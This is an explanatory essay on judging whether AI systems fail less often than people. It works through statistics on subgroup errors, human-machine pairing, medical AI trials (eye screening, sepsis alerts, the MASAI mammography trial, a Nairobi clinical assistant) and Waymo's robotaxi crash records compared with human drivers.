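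### Failures concentrated on one group

An overall failure rate can fall while one group's rate rises. Suppose a clinic has 9,000 patients from a majority group and 1,000 from a minority, and its doctors err on 5% of patients in each group. A program errs on 3% of the majority and 12% of the minority.

| | Majority (9,000) | Minority (1,000) | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors by doctors | 450 | 50 | 500 |
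| Errors by the program | 270 | 120 | 390 |

The program makes 22% fewer errors overall but more than twice as many in the minority. It would pass the release rule but fail Koopman and Widen's requirement that no vulnerable group face more danger.

The 2020 ImageNet experiment provides a measured example, with groups of photographs rather than patients. On the original images, the best program made slightly fewer errors than the five people did on average, but on the 590 categories of objects it did worse than all five. Replacing the people with the program would therefore have slightly lowered the overall error rate but raised the rate for objects by at least two thirds. The program's better overall result came from the remaining images, which are mostly of animals. If the images were spread evenly over all 1,000 categories, people must have erred on at least 7% of these remaining images,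 and the program on about 4%.

Testing can easily miss a high error rate in a small group. If a group makes up 2% of patients, a test with 1,000 randomly chosen patients includes about 20 of them. Doctors who err on 5% would make one error in that group on average, and a program that errs on 12% would make two or three, a difference far too small to notice. Developers can recruit more patients from such groups. They should also choose the groups in advance, because someone who checks 20 groups at the usual 5% significance level has about a 64% chance of finding a difference in at least one, even if the program treats them all equally well.

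If the program does worse for a known group, the clinic can use it for everyone else and leave that group to the doctors. That only works if staff can tell beforehand which patients belong to the group.

### When different errors help

Different errors can also be useful, because a person and a machine that fail on different cases can catch each other's mistakes. Liu and colleagues estimated the potential gain. One of their programs was right on 85.0% of the photographs and one of the workers on 81.9%, and at least one of the two was right on 95.8%. When they paired the same program with a second program that was right on 90.0%, at least one was right on only 92.3%, so the worker was the more useful partner despite being less accurate than the second program.

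Those figures assume that somebody always knows which answer to choose. Liu and colleagues also tried a rule that could work in practice, taking the worker's answer whenever the program's confidence was low. This raised the first program's accuracy to about 90.1%, roughly what the better program achieved alone. Adding a worker to the better program raised its accuracy to 92.7%. The researchers chose the confidence threshold using the test photographs, so the gains might be slightly smaller on new ones.

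How a person and a machine combine their answers matters as much as how different their errors are. Suppose 1,000 patients have tumours and 9,000 don't. A doctor misses 5% of the tumours and a program misses 4%, and they raise false alarms for 5% and 4% of the patients without tumours. If their errors are independent and either can order a follow-up, missed tumours fall from 50 for the doctor alone to two, but false alarms rise from 450 to 792. If the doctor also misses half of the tumours that the program misses, 20 go undetected instead of two. A third reader could settle disagreements and avoid many of the false alarms, but this would add work. Trials of doctors and programs reading scans together can show whether the gain holds up in a clinic.

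The doctor also has to form an opinion before seeing the program's answer. People who see a recommendation first may adopt it, and then the second check adds little. The arrangement also won't last if doctors lose their skill because the program does most of the reading. The clinic has to keep giving them enough cases to stay in practice, including some that are easy for the program.

This argument supports adding a machine as a second reader, even one that is less accurate than the average person. It is much weaker for a machine that works alone. There is time to get a second opinion on a scan, but when a car has half a second to brake, a passenger's ability to recognise what the computer missed will not prevent the crash.

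## Medical trials and what happened in clinics

Researchers now evaluate learning systems with medicine's established methods for testing whether a new drug or device works on patients. The evidence comes in stages, each slower and more expensive than the last but closer to ordinary care.

The cheapest kind of study is a *test on stored images*, where the program reads old scans whose diagnoses researchers already know. In a *reader study*, doctors read the same scans as the program. A *prospective trial* enrols patients first and then runs the program on all of them, so nobody can pick convenient cases afterwards. A *randomised trial* assigns patients or doctors at random to care with or without the program, so any later difference between the groups comes either from the program or from chance. Once the program is in general use, hospitals can *monitor* its results.

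| Design | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Stored images | How often the program errs on those images | Whether a clinic's images are similar |
| Reader study | Whether it errs less than those doctors on those images | How well doctors do at work, with the patient in front of them |
| Prospective trial | How often it errs in clinics with ordinary staff | Whether patients are better off |
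| Randomised trial | Whether care with the program beats ordinary care | Other hospitals and later versions |
| Monitoring in use | Whether the results last | What would have happened without the program |

A good reader study is enough to satisfy the release rule, although a program can still fail at each of the later stages.

### Misses against false alarms

A reader looking for a disease can miss it in someone who has it or suspect it in someone who doesn't. *Sensitivity* is the share of patients with the disease whom the reader identifies, and *specificity* is the share of patients without it whom the reader clears. An overall failure rate combines the two kinds of error, weighted by how common the disease is.

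Suppose reader A has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, while reader B has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95%.

| Patients | Errors by A | Errors by B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000, of whom 100 are sick | 10 missed + 90 false alarms = 100 | 30 missed + 45 false alarms = 75 |
| 1,000, of whom 400 are sick | 40 missed + 60 false alarms = 100 | 120 missed + 30 false alarms = 150 |

B has the lower failure rate in the first group and A has the lower rate in the second, although neither reads differently from one group to the other. Even in the first group, B misses 20 more sick people than A and has the lower failure rate only by sending 45 fewer healthy people for a follow-up.

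For rare diseases, the failure rate is almost useless as a release standard. In MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial described below, about seven women in 1,000 in the ordinary screening group had a cancer that doctors found at screening or in the following two years. Pairs of radiologists missed about two of the seven and raised false alarms for about 15 healthy women, making about 17 errors per 1,000 women. A program that called every mammogram normal would make only seven, so it would meet the standard without finding any cancers.

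Hospitals can often choose the balance between misses and false alarms. Many programs give each patient a score, and the hospital decides how high the score must be to trigger an alarm. With a lower threshold, the same program finds more disease and raises more false alarms. Researchers summarise a program's performance across all thresholds with the *area under the curve*, which is the probability that the program gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. A coin toss would achieve 0.5 and a perfect program 1. The measure is useful for comparing programs, but a hospital can't use it to work out how many alarms its staff will have to answer.

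Trials often aim to show *non-inferiority*, meaning that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. Suppose doctors miss 10% of tumours and the margin is three percentage points. If a trial estimates the program's miss rate at between 9% and 12%, the program passes, even though it may be slightly worse than the doctors. This is still stricter than the "human parity" that Microsoft's translation team claimed. If a small trial could only narrow the miss rate to between 6% and 16%, the program would fail the non-inferiority test but could still count as reaching parity. But standards can slip if each new program only has to be non-inferior to the last.

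### A program approved to work alone

In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a program that looks for diabetic retinopathy, for use without a doctor interpreting the images. It was the first such authorisation in any field of medicine. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the prospective trial that supported it.

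The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care practices. Staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures for the program after four hours of training. Certified photographers then took wider, stereoscopic pictures of the same eyes, and experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded those. The reference grades therefore drew on information that the program did not have. The developer paid for the trial, but an outside firm locked the program and kept the developer from accessing it until the trial ended.

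The trial judged the program against fixed figures rather than against doctors' performance. The targets, discussed with the FDA beforehand, were a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 82.5%. The program achieved a sensitivity of 87.2%, finding 173 of the 198 people with more than mild disease, and a specificity of 90.7%. Passing the formal test was easier than meeting the targets, because the trial only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below 85%.

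Fixed targets avoid the question of which doctors to use as a benchmark. That choice would have mattered a lot here, because earlier studies had measured the sensitivity of ophthalmologists who examined patients' eyes directly at 33%, 34% and 73%, and a mediocre program could have beaten the first two groups. But fixed targets still have to be justified, and these partly reflected how many patients the developer expected to enrol.

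On stored images, an almost identical version of the program had reached a sensitivity of 97%. In the clinics it missed about 13 of every 100 sick patients instead of three. Abràmoff and colleagues partly blame less experienced photographers and less selected patients. Another likely reason is that the clinical trial checked the program against a better standard. The laboratory's experts had graded the same limited pictures the program used, so they could not mark it wrong for missing disease that the pictures didn't show. The program's true sensitivity was probably never as high as 97%.

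A comparison with specialists can also be too strict. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes get the eye examinations that doctors recommend. If specialists examined half of patients and found 90% of the disease among them, they would find 45% of it overall. A program that found only 80% of the disease among the patients it examined would find 48% overall if it reached 60% of patients. Access can improve that much. According to *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, a randomised trial called ACCESS found that an autonomous system raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100%.

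A specialist would also look for other diseases. In the IDx-DR trial, the program did not flag six people with signs of possible glaucoma and 13 with signs of possible macular degeneration, because its developers had not designed it to. A clinic that replaces the specialist's visit with the program will miss such signs, and the program's failure rate doesn't include those misses.

Developers still use this design. In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) report three prospective trials of a similar system, AEYE-DS, with more than 1,200 patients. They too compared the system with expert graders at a reading centre. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes AEYE-DS.

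### What claims of parity rested on

Most early claims that a program matched doctors came from much weaker studies. *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (Nagendran, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 81 non-randomised studies that compared deep learning programs with experts in reading medical images. In 61 of the abstracts, researchers claimed that the program was at least comparable to clinicians. Only nine of the 81 studies were prospective, and only six took place in a working clinic. The median number of experts per study was four, so one unusually good or bad doctor could decide the comparison. The reviewers rated 58 of the studies at high risk of bias.

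Seven studies concluded that their program was ready for clinical use, but only two of them had tested it prospectively in real conditions. None of the 23 abstracts that claimed superiority mentioned a need for further prospective trials.

Human comparison groups have since grown, at least in cancer. *Externally validated and clinically useful machine learning algorithms to support patient-related decision-making* reviews 56 studies of cancer algorithms, 40 of which compared the algorithm with clinicians. These comparisons used an average of 12 clinicians per model, with a range of one to 109.

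Nagendran and colleagues found only two completed randomised trials. One tested whether a program could do the doctor's job. It enrolled 350 children at eye clinics in China and compared a program for diagnosing cataracts with senior consultants. The program's diagnoses were right in 87% of cases, compared with 99% for the consultants. In an earlier non-randomised test, the program had been right in 98% of cases. Its advice on whether to operate was right 71% of the time, compared with 97% for the consultants. Patients were slightly more satisfied with the program, perhaps because it took 2.8 minutes instead of 8.5. A clinic that relied on satisfaction surveys to monitor the program might not have noticed that it was less accurate than the consultants.

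In the other trial, doctors performed colonoscopies on 1,058 patients, some with the help of a program that sounded an alert when it detected a polyp. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 29% of patients examined with the program and 20% of those examined without it. This supports giving doctors the program, but it doesn't show how well the program would do without them. Most later trials have also tested a person and a machine together.

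### Eye screening in Thailand and sepsis alarms in Michigan

Patients in Thailand could wait up to ten weeks for a specialist to read their retinal photographs, according to Slashdot's *Google's Medical AI Was Super Accurate in a Lab*. Google's program for diabetic retinopathy needed less than ten minutes and was more than 90% accurate. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared the program with human graders on 25,326 images from Thailand's screening programme. The comparison used only gradable images, so it couldn't show what would happen to patients whose photographs were too poor to read.

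In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that were using the program. It required photographs of a certain quality, which clinics with limited resources had trouble providing. The study was not designed to measure accuracy, but rejected images can reduce the share of disease a program finds. If a program finds 90% of the disease in readable photographs, cannot read one photograph in five, and nobody follows up those patients, it finds only 72% of the disease. A human grader who finds 75% in photographs of every quality would find more overall, even though the program finds more in the readable ones.

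Hundreds of American hospitals were already using the Epic Sepsis Model before independent researchers published a test of it. The model uses patients' electronic records to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The area under the curve was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documents, as Fierce Healthcare reported in *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. At the threshold the hospital used, the model had a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%. It missed about 1,700 of the 2,552 sepsis cases and raised about seven false alarms for every correct one.

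The model classified roughly 80% of hospital stays correctly, compared with about 93% for a model that never raised an alarm. MedCity News (2021) reported that the model classified patients correctly only 63% of the time, mistaking its area under the curve for its accuracy.

Part of the gap comes from Epic's use of billing codes to define sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but he considers this definition imprecise. The more relevant benchmark for a hospital is what its doctors would have noticed without the model, and Wong told reporters that the model added little to usual care.

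Epic has since updated the model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems and reports an area under the curve of 0.82 to 0.92. This is much better than the earlier version, although results varied between hospitals and false alarms were still common. The score also depends on what is counted. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the updated model scores 0.86 if each hospital stay counts once, but only 0.62 if each of its repeated predictions counts separately. Nurses have to respond to individual alerts, and by that count there were about 24 false alerts for every true one.

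Monitoring can be as simple as listening to staff. According to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, the University of Michigan paused the original model's alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after its first Covid patient arrived, because nurses complained that there were too many. Accuracy is harder to monitor once doctors act on the alerts. If an early alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics and the patient never develops sepsis, the alert will be recorded as a false alarm even if the antibiotics prevented the sepsis.

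### The Swedish breast-screening trial

The strongest current evidence comes from breast screening. In many programmes two radiologists read every mammogram, and radiologists are in short supply. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women either to this double reading or to an arrangement in which a program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The program also supported the radiologists' decisions as they read.

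The researchers first checked that the new arrangement wasn't missing cancers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports interim results for 80,033 women. Radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with the program and 5.1 without it, a difference that could have been due to chance. The full results, available by 2025, were clearer. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that radiologists with the program found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, with 44% less reading work and no significant rise in false alarms.

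Finding more cancers does not always help patients, because some grow too slowly ever to cause harm. The researchers therefore also counted the failures that matter most, *interval cancers*, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the results in January in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the program and 1.76 without it.

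With about 53,000 women in each group, that is 82 interval cancers against 93. Chance typically moves such a difference by about 13, more than the 11 that separated the groups. By a rough calculation, the program's true effect could range from a third fewer interval cancers to almost a fifth more. This was enough to show non-inferiority, but not a reduction. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* nevertheless presents the 12% difference as an established benefit. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, reports a 16% drop in invasive interval cancers, which is based on even fewer cases.

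Sensitivity rose significantly, from 73.8% to 80.5%, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. But the trial calculated sensitivity by dividing the cancers found at screening by the total of those cancers and the interval cancers, so every extra cancer found at screening raises it, even one that would never have caused harm. Together, the two kinds come to about 8.0 known cancers per 1,000 women with the program and 6.8 without it. Because the trial assigned women at random, both groups should have had about the same number of tumours, so the extra 1.2 per 1,000 must be mostly cancers that had not yet been detected in the other group, or never would be.

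The European expert panel considers most of these extra detections beneficial, because the tumours were mainly small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is plausible, since invasive tumours are more likely to become dangerous. But small tumours would also be expected if screening were picking up harmless cancers. If the extra cancers were dangerous ones caught early, later screening rounds should find fewer cancers in the group that had the program.

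Studies of stored mammograms suggested a larger effect on interval cancers. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) tested whether the program could have pointed to the tumours in the earlier mammograms of 429 women with interval cancers. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the version used in the trial gave its highest score to 45% of mammograms that preceded an interval cancer. If radiologists had recalled all those women and found the tumours, interval cancers would have fallen by almost half. In the trial, however, a high score only sent the mammogram to two radiologists, who might still see nothing suspicious in it.

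The newer version gives its highest score to more of the cancers that screening finds, but it does no better on interval cancers, giving that score to 44.5% of those mammograms. The rules for updating medical software determine whether a hospital may rely on the trial when it installs the new version.

MASAI is good evidence for releasing the program into this arrangement, where it mostly replaces one of two radiologists. It doesn't show how often the program would fail alone, because a radiologist read every mammogram. Other researchers have added the program to two radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study. The radiologists didn't see the program's results, but a high enough score from the program sent a mammogram to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had selected it. This design makes the most direct use of the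 fact that the program and the radiologists make different errors, but it doesn't reduce the radiologists' reading.

### An assistant in Nairobi's clinics

Primary care is a broader task than breast screening because it covers almost any complaint. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied a language-model assistant at 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi. Most clinicians there are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. The assistant, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the patient's record as the clinician fills it in, and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician has to acknowledge a red warning but can ignore the advice.

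In a study of almost 40,000 visits, Penda randomly gave the assistant to about half of its clinicians. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the assistant, rated the written records of 5,666 visits. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the assistant.

The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. Care with the assistant clearly beat the human average at these clinics, but the physicians still found a treatment error in about half of those visits. A comparison with the people who now do the job can show that a tool helps without showing that the resulting care is good.

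These rates depend heavily on who does the rating. When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only fair, with a κ of 0.22 to 0.29. The raters also saw only the records, and the assistant encouraged clinicians to write longer notes. Some of the improvement may therefore be in the notes rather than the care, particularly the 32% fall in history-taking errors.

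It is also unclear whether patients got better faster with the assistant. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the assistant's group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call. Patients may also be poor judges of their treatment, since those who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the assistant and 13.0 without it, so a busy clinic might have to see fewer people. OpenAI funded the study and took part in its analysis.

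The assistant helped much less at first. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could have been chance, and clinicians with the assistant left almost as many red warnings unresolved as those who could not see them. Penda made the program faster, coached clinicians, and showed them how their use of warnings compared with their colleagues'. The share of visits with an unresolved red warning then fell from between 35% and 40% to 20%, and the reduction in treatment errors grew to 13%. The model was the same throughout, so a test of the model alone could not have predicted either result.

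For clinicians without the assistant, Penda ran the program in *shadow mode*, where it recorded its warnings without showing them to anyone. Developers could use shadow mode before release to measure a program's errors on a clinic's real patients without putting those patients at risk, although it can't show how staff will respond to the warnings. In one of these cases, a young adult with chest pain died after the program produced several red warnings that the clinician couldn't see. An infant in the group with the assistant also died after red warnings, and it isn't clear whether the clinician saw them.

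The results do not support letting the program work alone. The physicians found diagnostic errors in about 21% of the visits where the program's final signal for the diagnosis was green.

### When people rely on the answer

Members of the public already use chatbots without a clinician. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), physicians examined 888 answers that four chatbots gave to 222 questions of the kind patients ask. They judged between 5% and 13% of the answers unsafe, depending on the chatbot. No doctors answered the same questions, so the study cannot show whether the chatbots did worse than doctors would have. It also tested only the chatbots, and a real patient may leave out an important symptom or misunderstand a correct answer. Even a perfect score would therefore not show that patients make better decisions with a chatbot's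 help.

Trained users can make mistakes too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians made 736 paired decisions about skin conditions to test whether a language model helped them. The invitation didn't tell them that some of the model's answers or citations were wrong. The model made them more accurate overall, but they also relied on it when it was wrong.

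Suppose a model errs on 14% of cases. A doctor who always follows it will also err on 14%, while a doctor who catches half of its mistakes and wrongly overrules 3% of its correct answers will err on just under 10%. The model's failure rate is the same for both doctors, so to learn which result a hospital will get, researchers have to test the model with the people who will use it and include cases where it is wrong.

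## Crash records of driverless cars

Robotaxis carry passengers in several American cities with nobody in the driver's seat. Their crash records are therefore the most direct evidence of whether a machine working without a person beside it fails less often than people do outside a controlled setting. Nearly all the useful evidence comes from one company, Waymo, and researchers have to process it heavily before they can compare it with human drivers' records.

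### Why the raw counts do not compare

Waymo's reported crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes*. The company had put many more cars on the road, so the increase is weak evidence of how well they drive. Per million miles, Waymo's reported crashes fell from about 57 in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026, but the reporting rules changed during that period, which makes the fall hard to interpret.

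From 2021, the road safety regulator NHTSA required robotaxi companies to report any physical contact, however slight. One report describes a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. In June 2025 NHTSA raised the threshold closer to the one for ordinary drivers, who usually have to report a crash to the police only if it causes injury or more than $1,000 in damage. Many drivers don't report even those crashes, often because they fear a higher insurance premium (Axios, *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot*, 2026). About half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a press release from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety.

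This difference is large enough to reverse the result. Between July 2021 and December 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had 372 reported crashes on public roads in about 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million miles. Police in the same areas recorded about 4.1 per million miles for human drivers. Anyone who compared those two figures would conclude that Waymo's cars crashed almost twice as often.

The reports may also be biased in the companies' favour, since the companies write them. Sceptics quoted by the Los Angeles Times warn that companies have an incentive to leave out or misclassify incidents. Cruise, then a rival of Waymo, signed a consent order with NHTSA after failing to report a pedestrian crash fully. Waymo answers that its cars' sensors detect even minor contacts and that NHTSA can investigate inconsistent reports.

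Companies don't have to publish their mileage at all. Only Waymo publishes enough to calculate a failure rate.

### The insurance institute's study

In *Rise of the machines*, a study for IIHS, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) tried to make the crash records of robotaxis and human drivers comparable by asking which robotaxi crashes an ordinary driver would have reported.

They started with 1,692 company reports, many of them duplicates or updates, which described 977 separate incidents. They removed 239 that happened off public roads, happened while a person was driving, or weren't crashes, such as a parking gate coming down on a car. They also removed two with no usable description, which left 736.

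The three researchers then read the companies' descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They always counted a crash in which an airbag deployed, but usually not one in which someone complained of pain and then left the scene. They accepted any answer that two of the three agreed on and discussed the remaining cases. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, and counted both groups as police-reportable. Of those 159 crashes, 89 involved a Waymo, and 64 of those Waymo crashes happened with nobody in the driver's seat.

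The benchmark for human drivers used police records from the same urban areas as Waymo's driverless cars and left out freeways, where those cars did not yet operate.

| | Vehicles in crashes | Miles | Rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, driverless | 64 | 50 million | 1.28 |
| Human drivers | 901,525 | 222 billion | 4.06 |

Waymo's rate is 68% lower than the human rate. Allowing for chance alone, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is 60% to 75%.

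That interval doesn't include the larger uncertainty about whether the researchers judged the crashes correctly. They were sure about only 25 of Waymo's 64, and counting only those would give a rate of 0.5 per million. For Waymo's rate to equal the human one, they would have to have wrongly dismissed 139 of the 308 other driverless crashes.

Teoh and colleagues checked their judgements against signs of police involvement in the reports, which they found for 68% of the "yes" crashes, 42% of the "maybe" crashes and 16% of those they had rejected. Their conclusion that they had probably counted too many crashes is doubtful, because 16% of the 577 rejected crashes is about 92, slightly more than the roughly 88 accepted crashes with such signs. But even if 16% of Waymo's 308 rejected crashes were counted, the company's rate would be about 2.3 per million, 44% below the human rate. This correction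 is probably too large, because police may respond more readily when one of the cars is a robotaxi.

### Comparing the same cities and roads

The results differ a lot between cities:

| City | Waymo's driverless miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 |
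| Austin | 0.56 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 |

The overall human rate of 4.06 crashes per million miles weights each city by how much people drive there. Los Angeles accounts for 41% of human miles but 10% of Waymo's, and San Francisco for 12% of human miles but 32% of Waymo's. A fairer benchmark applies each city's human rate to Waymo's miles in that city, which gives about 192 crashes over Waymo's 50 million miles, or 3.8 per million. Waymo's rate is 67% below that, so the mix of cities hardly affects the result.

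In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3% or 4% above the human rate, depending on rounding. Waymo had two crashes, compared with an expected 1.9 for human drivers over the same distance. The 95% confidence interval for a count of two is 0.24 to 7.2, so Waymo's true rate could be from one-eighth to almost four times the human rate.

Waymo's crash rate in San Francisco was only 35% lower than the human rate, and there were enough crashes there to make this result worth explaining. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that it may reflect inconsistent police reporting. Police records support this explanation, since 53% of the recorded human crashes around San Francisco involved an injury or death, compared with 29% in Phoenix. Californian police therefore probably record fewer minor crashes. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate in San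 Francisco was about 76% lower than the human rate, although Waymo had only five such crashes there.

Even with freeways left out, Waymo and human drivers also used different mixes of roads. Almost half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human crashes. About a fifth of the human crashes, and none of Waymo's, happened where the limit was above 45. This probably makes Waymo look safer in comparisons of severe crashes, because slow collisions hurt fewer people. The effect on total crashes is less clear, since busy city streets tend to have more crashes per mile. Researchers can't correct for the difference because nobody publishes the mileage by speed limit.

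Unlike a human-driven car, a robotaxi can also drive empty, which leaves fewer people to injure in a crash. Waymo's cars were empty in 31 of its 64 crashes. Six of those 31 crashes involved an injury or had an unknown outcome, compared with 15 of the 33 with people on board. If the proportion had been as high for empty cars as for occupied ones, Waymo would have had 29 such crashes instead of 21, and its rate of such crashes would be 66% below the human rate instead of 75%.

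Empty driving also adds miles to each trip. Waymo doesn't publish what share of its miles are driven empty, but if it is half, as the crashes suggest, replacing someone's ten-mile drive takes 20 robotaxi miles, and crashes per trip fall by 37% instead of 68%. The correction would be smaller for a robotaxi that replaces an ordinary taxi, which also drives some miles empty.

The study is inconclusive for cyclists. Waymo's cars had three police-reportable crashes with bicycles, slightly more than the 2.5 expected at the human rate, and the interval for the ratio of actual to expected crashes runs from 0.38 to 3.69. The cars could therefore be much safer or much more dangerous for cyclists than human drivers are, even though their overall record is much better.

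Teoh and colleagues caution that having a lower crash rate than human drivers does not by itself make a robotaxi "safe", because the human benchmark includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers.

### Waymo's own figures

Waymo's researchers compare outcomes recorded for both driverless cars and human drivers, such as injuries and airbag deployments, so that they don't have to judge which crashes a person would have reported. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) compared the company's first 7.1 million driverless miles with human driving. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into 11 types.

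Waymo now publishes results for 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its percentages correspond to roughly these counts:

| Worst outcome for anyone in the crash | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
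| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |

These figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault. There were 86% fewer injury crashes with cyclists than expected (nine rather than 65), so the worrying upper end of the IIHS interval now looks unlikely.

The expected numbers depend on how Waymo builds its human benchmark. Kusano told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that his team filters the human data by vehicle type, road type and location. The team then divides the human injury rate by 0.68 to account for the 32% of injury crashes it assumes go unreported. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because human crash rates are usually higher in dense districts.

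Comparing the benchmarks with the police-recorded rates that IIHS used shows the effect of these adjustments. All figures are injury crashes per million miles.

| City | Waymo | Waymo's human benchmark | IIHS human rate | IIHS rate divided by 0.68 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1.36 | 2.00 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 1.75 | 2.57 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 1.44 | 2.12 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 1.28 | 1.88 |

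In Phoenix and Los Angeles, unreported crashes explain the whole difference between the benchmarks. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is still 3.6 times as high as the corrected IIHS rate, probably mainly because the IIHS figure covers Oakland and surrounding areas, while Waymo did most of its driving on crowded city streets. Waymo's benchmark may well be closer to the driving its cars do, but using it instead of the corrected IIHS rate raises Waymo's advantage in San Francisco from 64% to 90%.

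Dropping both adjustments gives a rough lower limit. At the IIHS rates, human drivers would have about 380 injury crashes over Waymo's miles in these four cities. Waymo had about 175, which is still 54% fewer, even though the human figure excludes unreported injury crashes.

The figure for serious injuries is also quite robust. Waymo recorded only three such crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human benchmark rate. Allowing for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. More than half of the expected crashes come from San Francisco. If the benchmark there were 3.6 times too high, the expected total would fall to about 35, still more than ten times what Waymo recorded.

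Waymo still can't adjust for some differences between its cars' driving and people's. Driving late at night is more dangerous, but researchers can't match the time of day because human mileage data are annual averages. None of the cities gets much snow. Matthew Raifman, who studies autonomous vehicles at Berkeley, told the Los Angeles Times that the cars are probably "quite safer" than people in most conditions, but only within the areas where they are allowed to operate today.

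Waymo decides whether its cars are safe enough to release by making a *safety case*, a structured argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk. After release, it uses the crash record to check whether that decision was right, but does not present these figures as proof that the cars are safe enough to release.

### Insurance claims

Insurance claims can include crashes that were never reported to the police, because people who want compensation have a reason to come forward. Luigi Di Lillo of the reinsurer Swiss Re and colleagues, some of them from Waymo, compared liability claims against Waymo with claims against human drivers. Waymo reports that over 3.8 million miles its cars had 76% fewer property damage claims and no bodily injury claims.

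A second study covered about 25 million miles and used two human benchmarks:

| Human benchmark | Property damage claims | Bodily injury claims |
|---|---|---|
| All insured vehicles | 88% fewer | 92% fewer |
| Vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021 | 86% fewer | 90% fewer |

The second row is relevant to Koopman and Widen's objection that a robotaxi's good record may come from its modern equipment rather than its computer driver. Newer cars had fewer claims than older ones, but that difference was much smaller than the difference between either group and Waymo.

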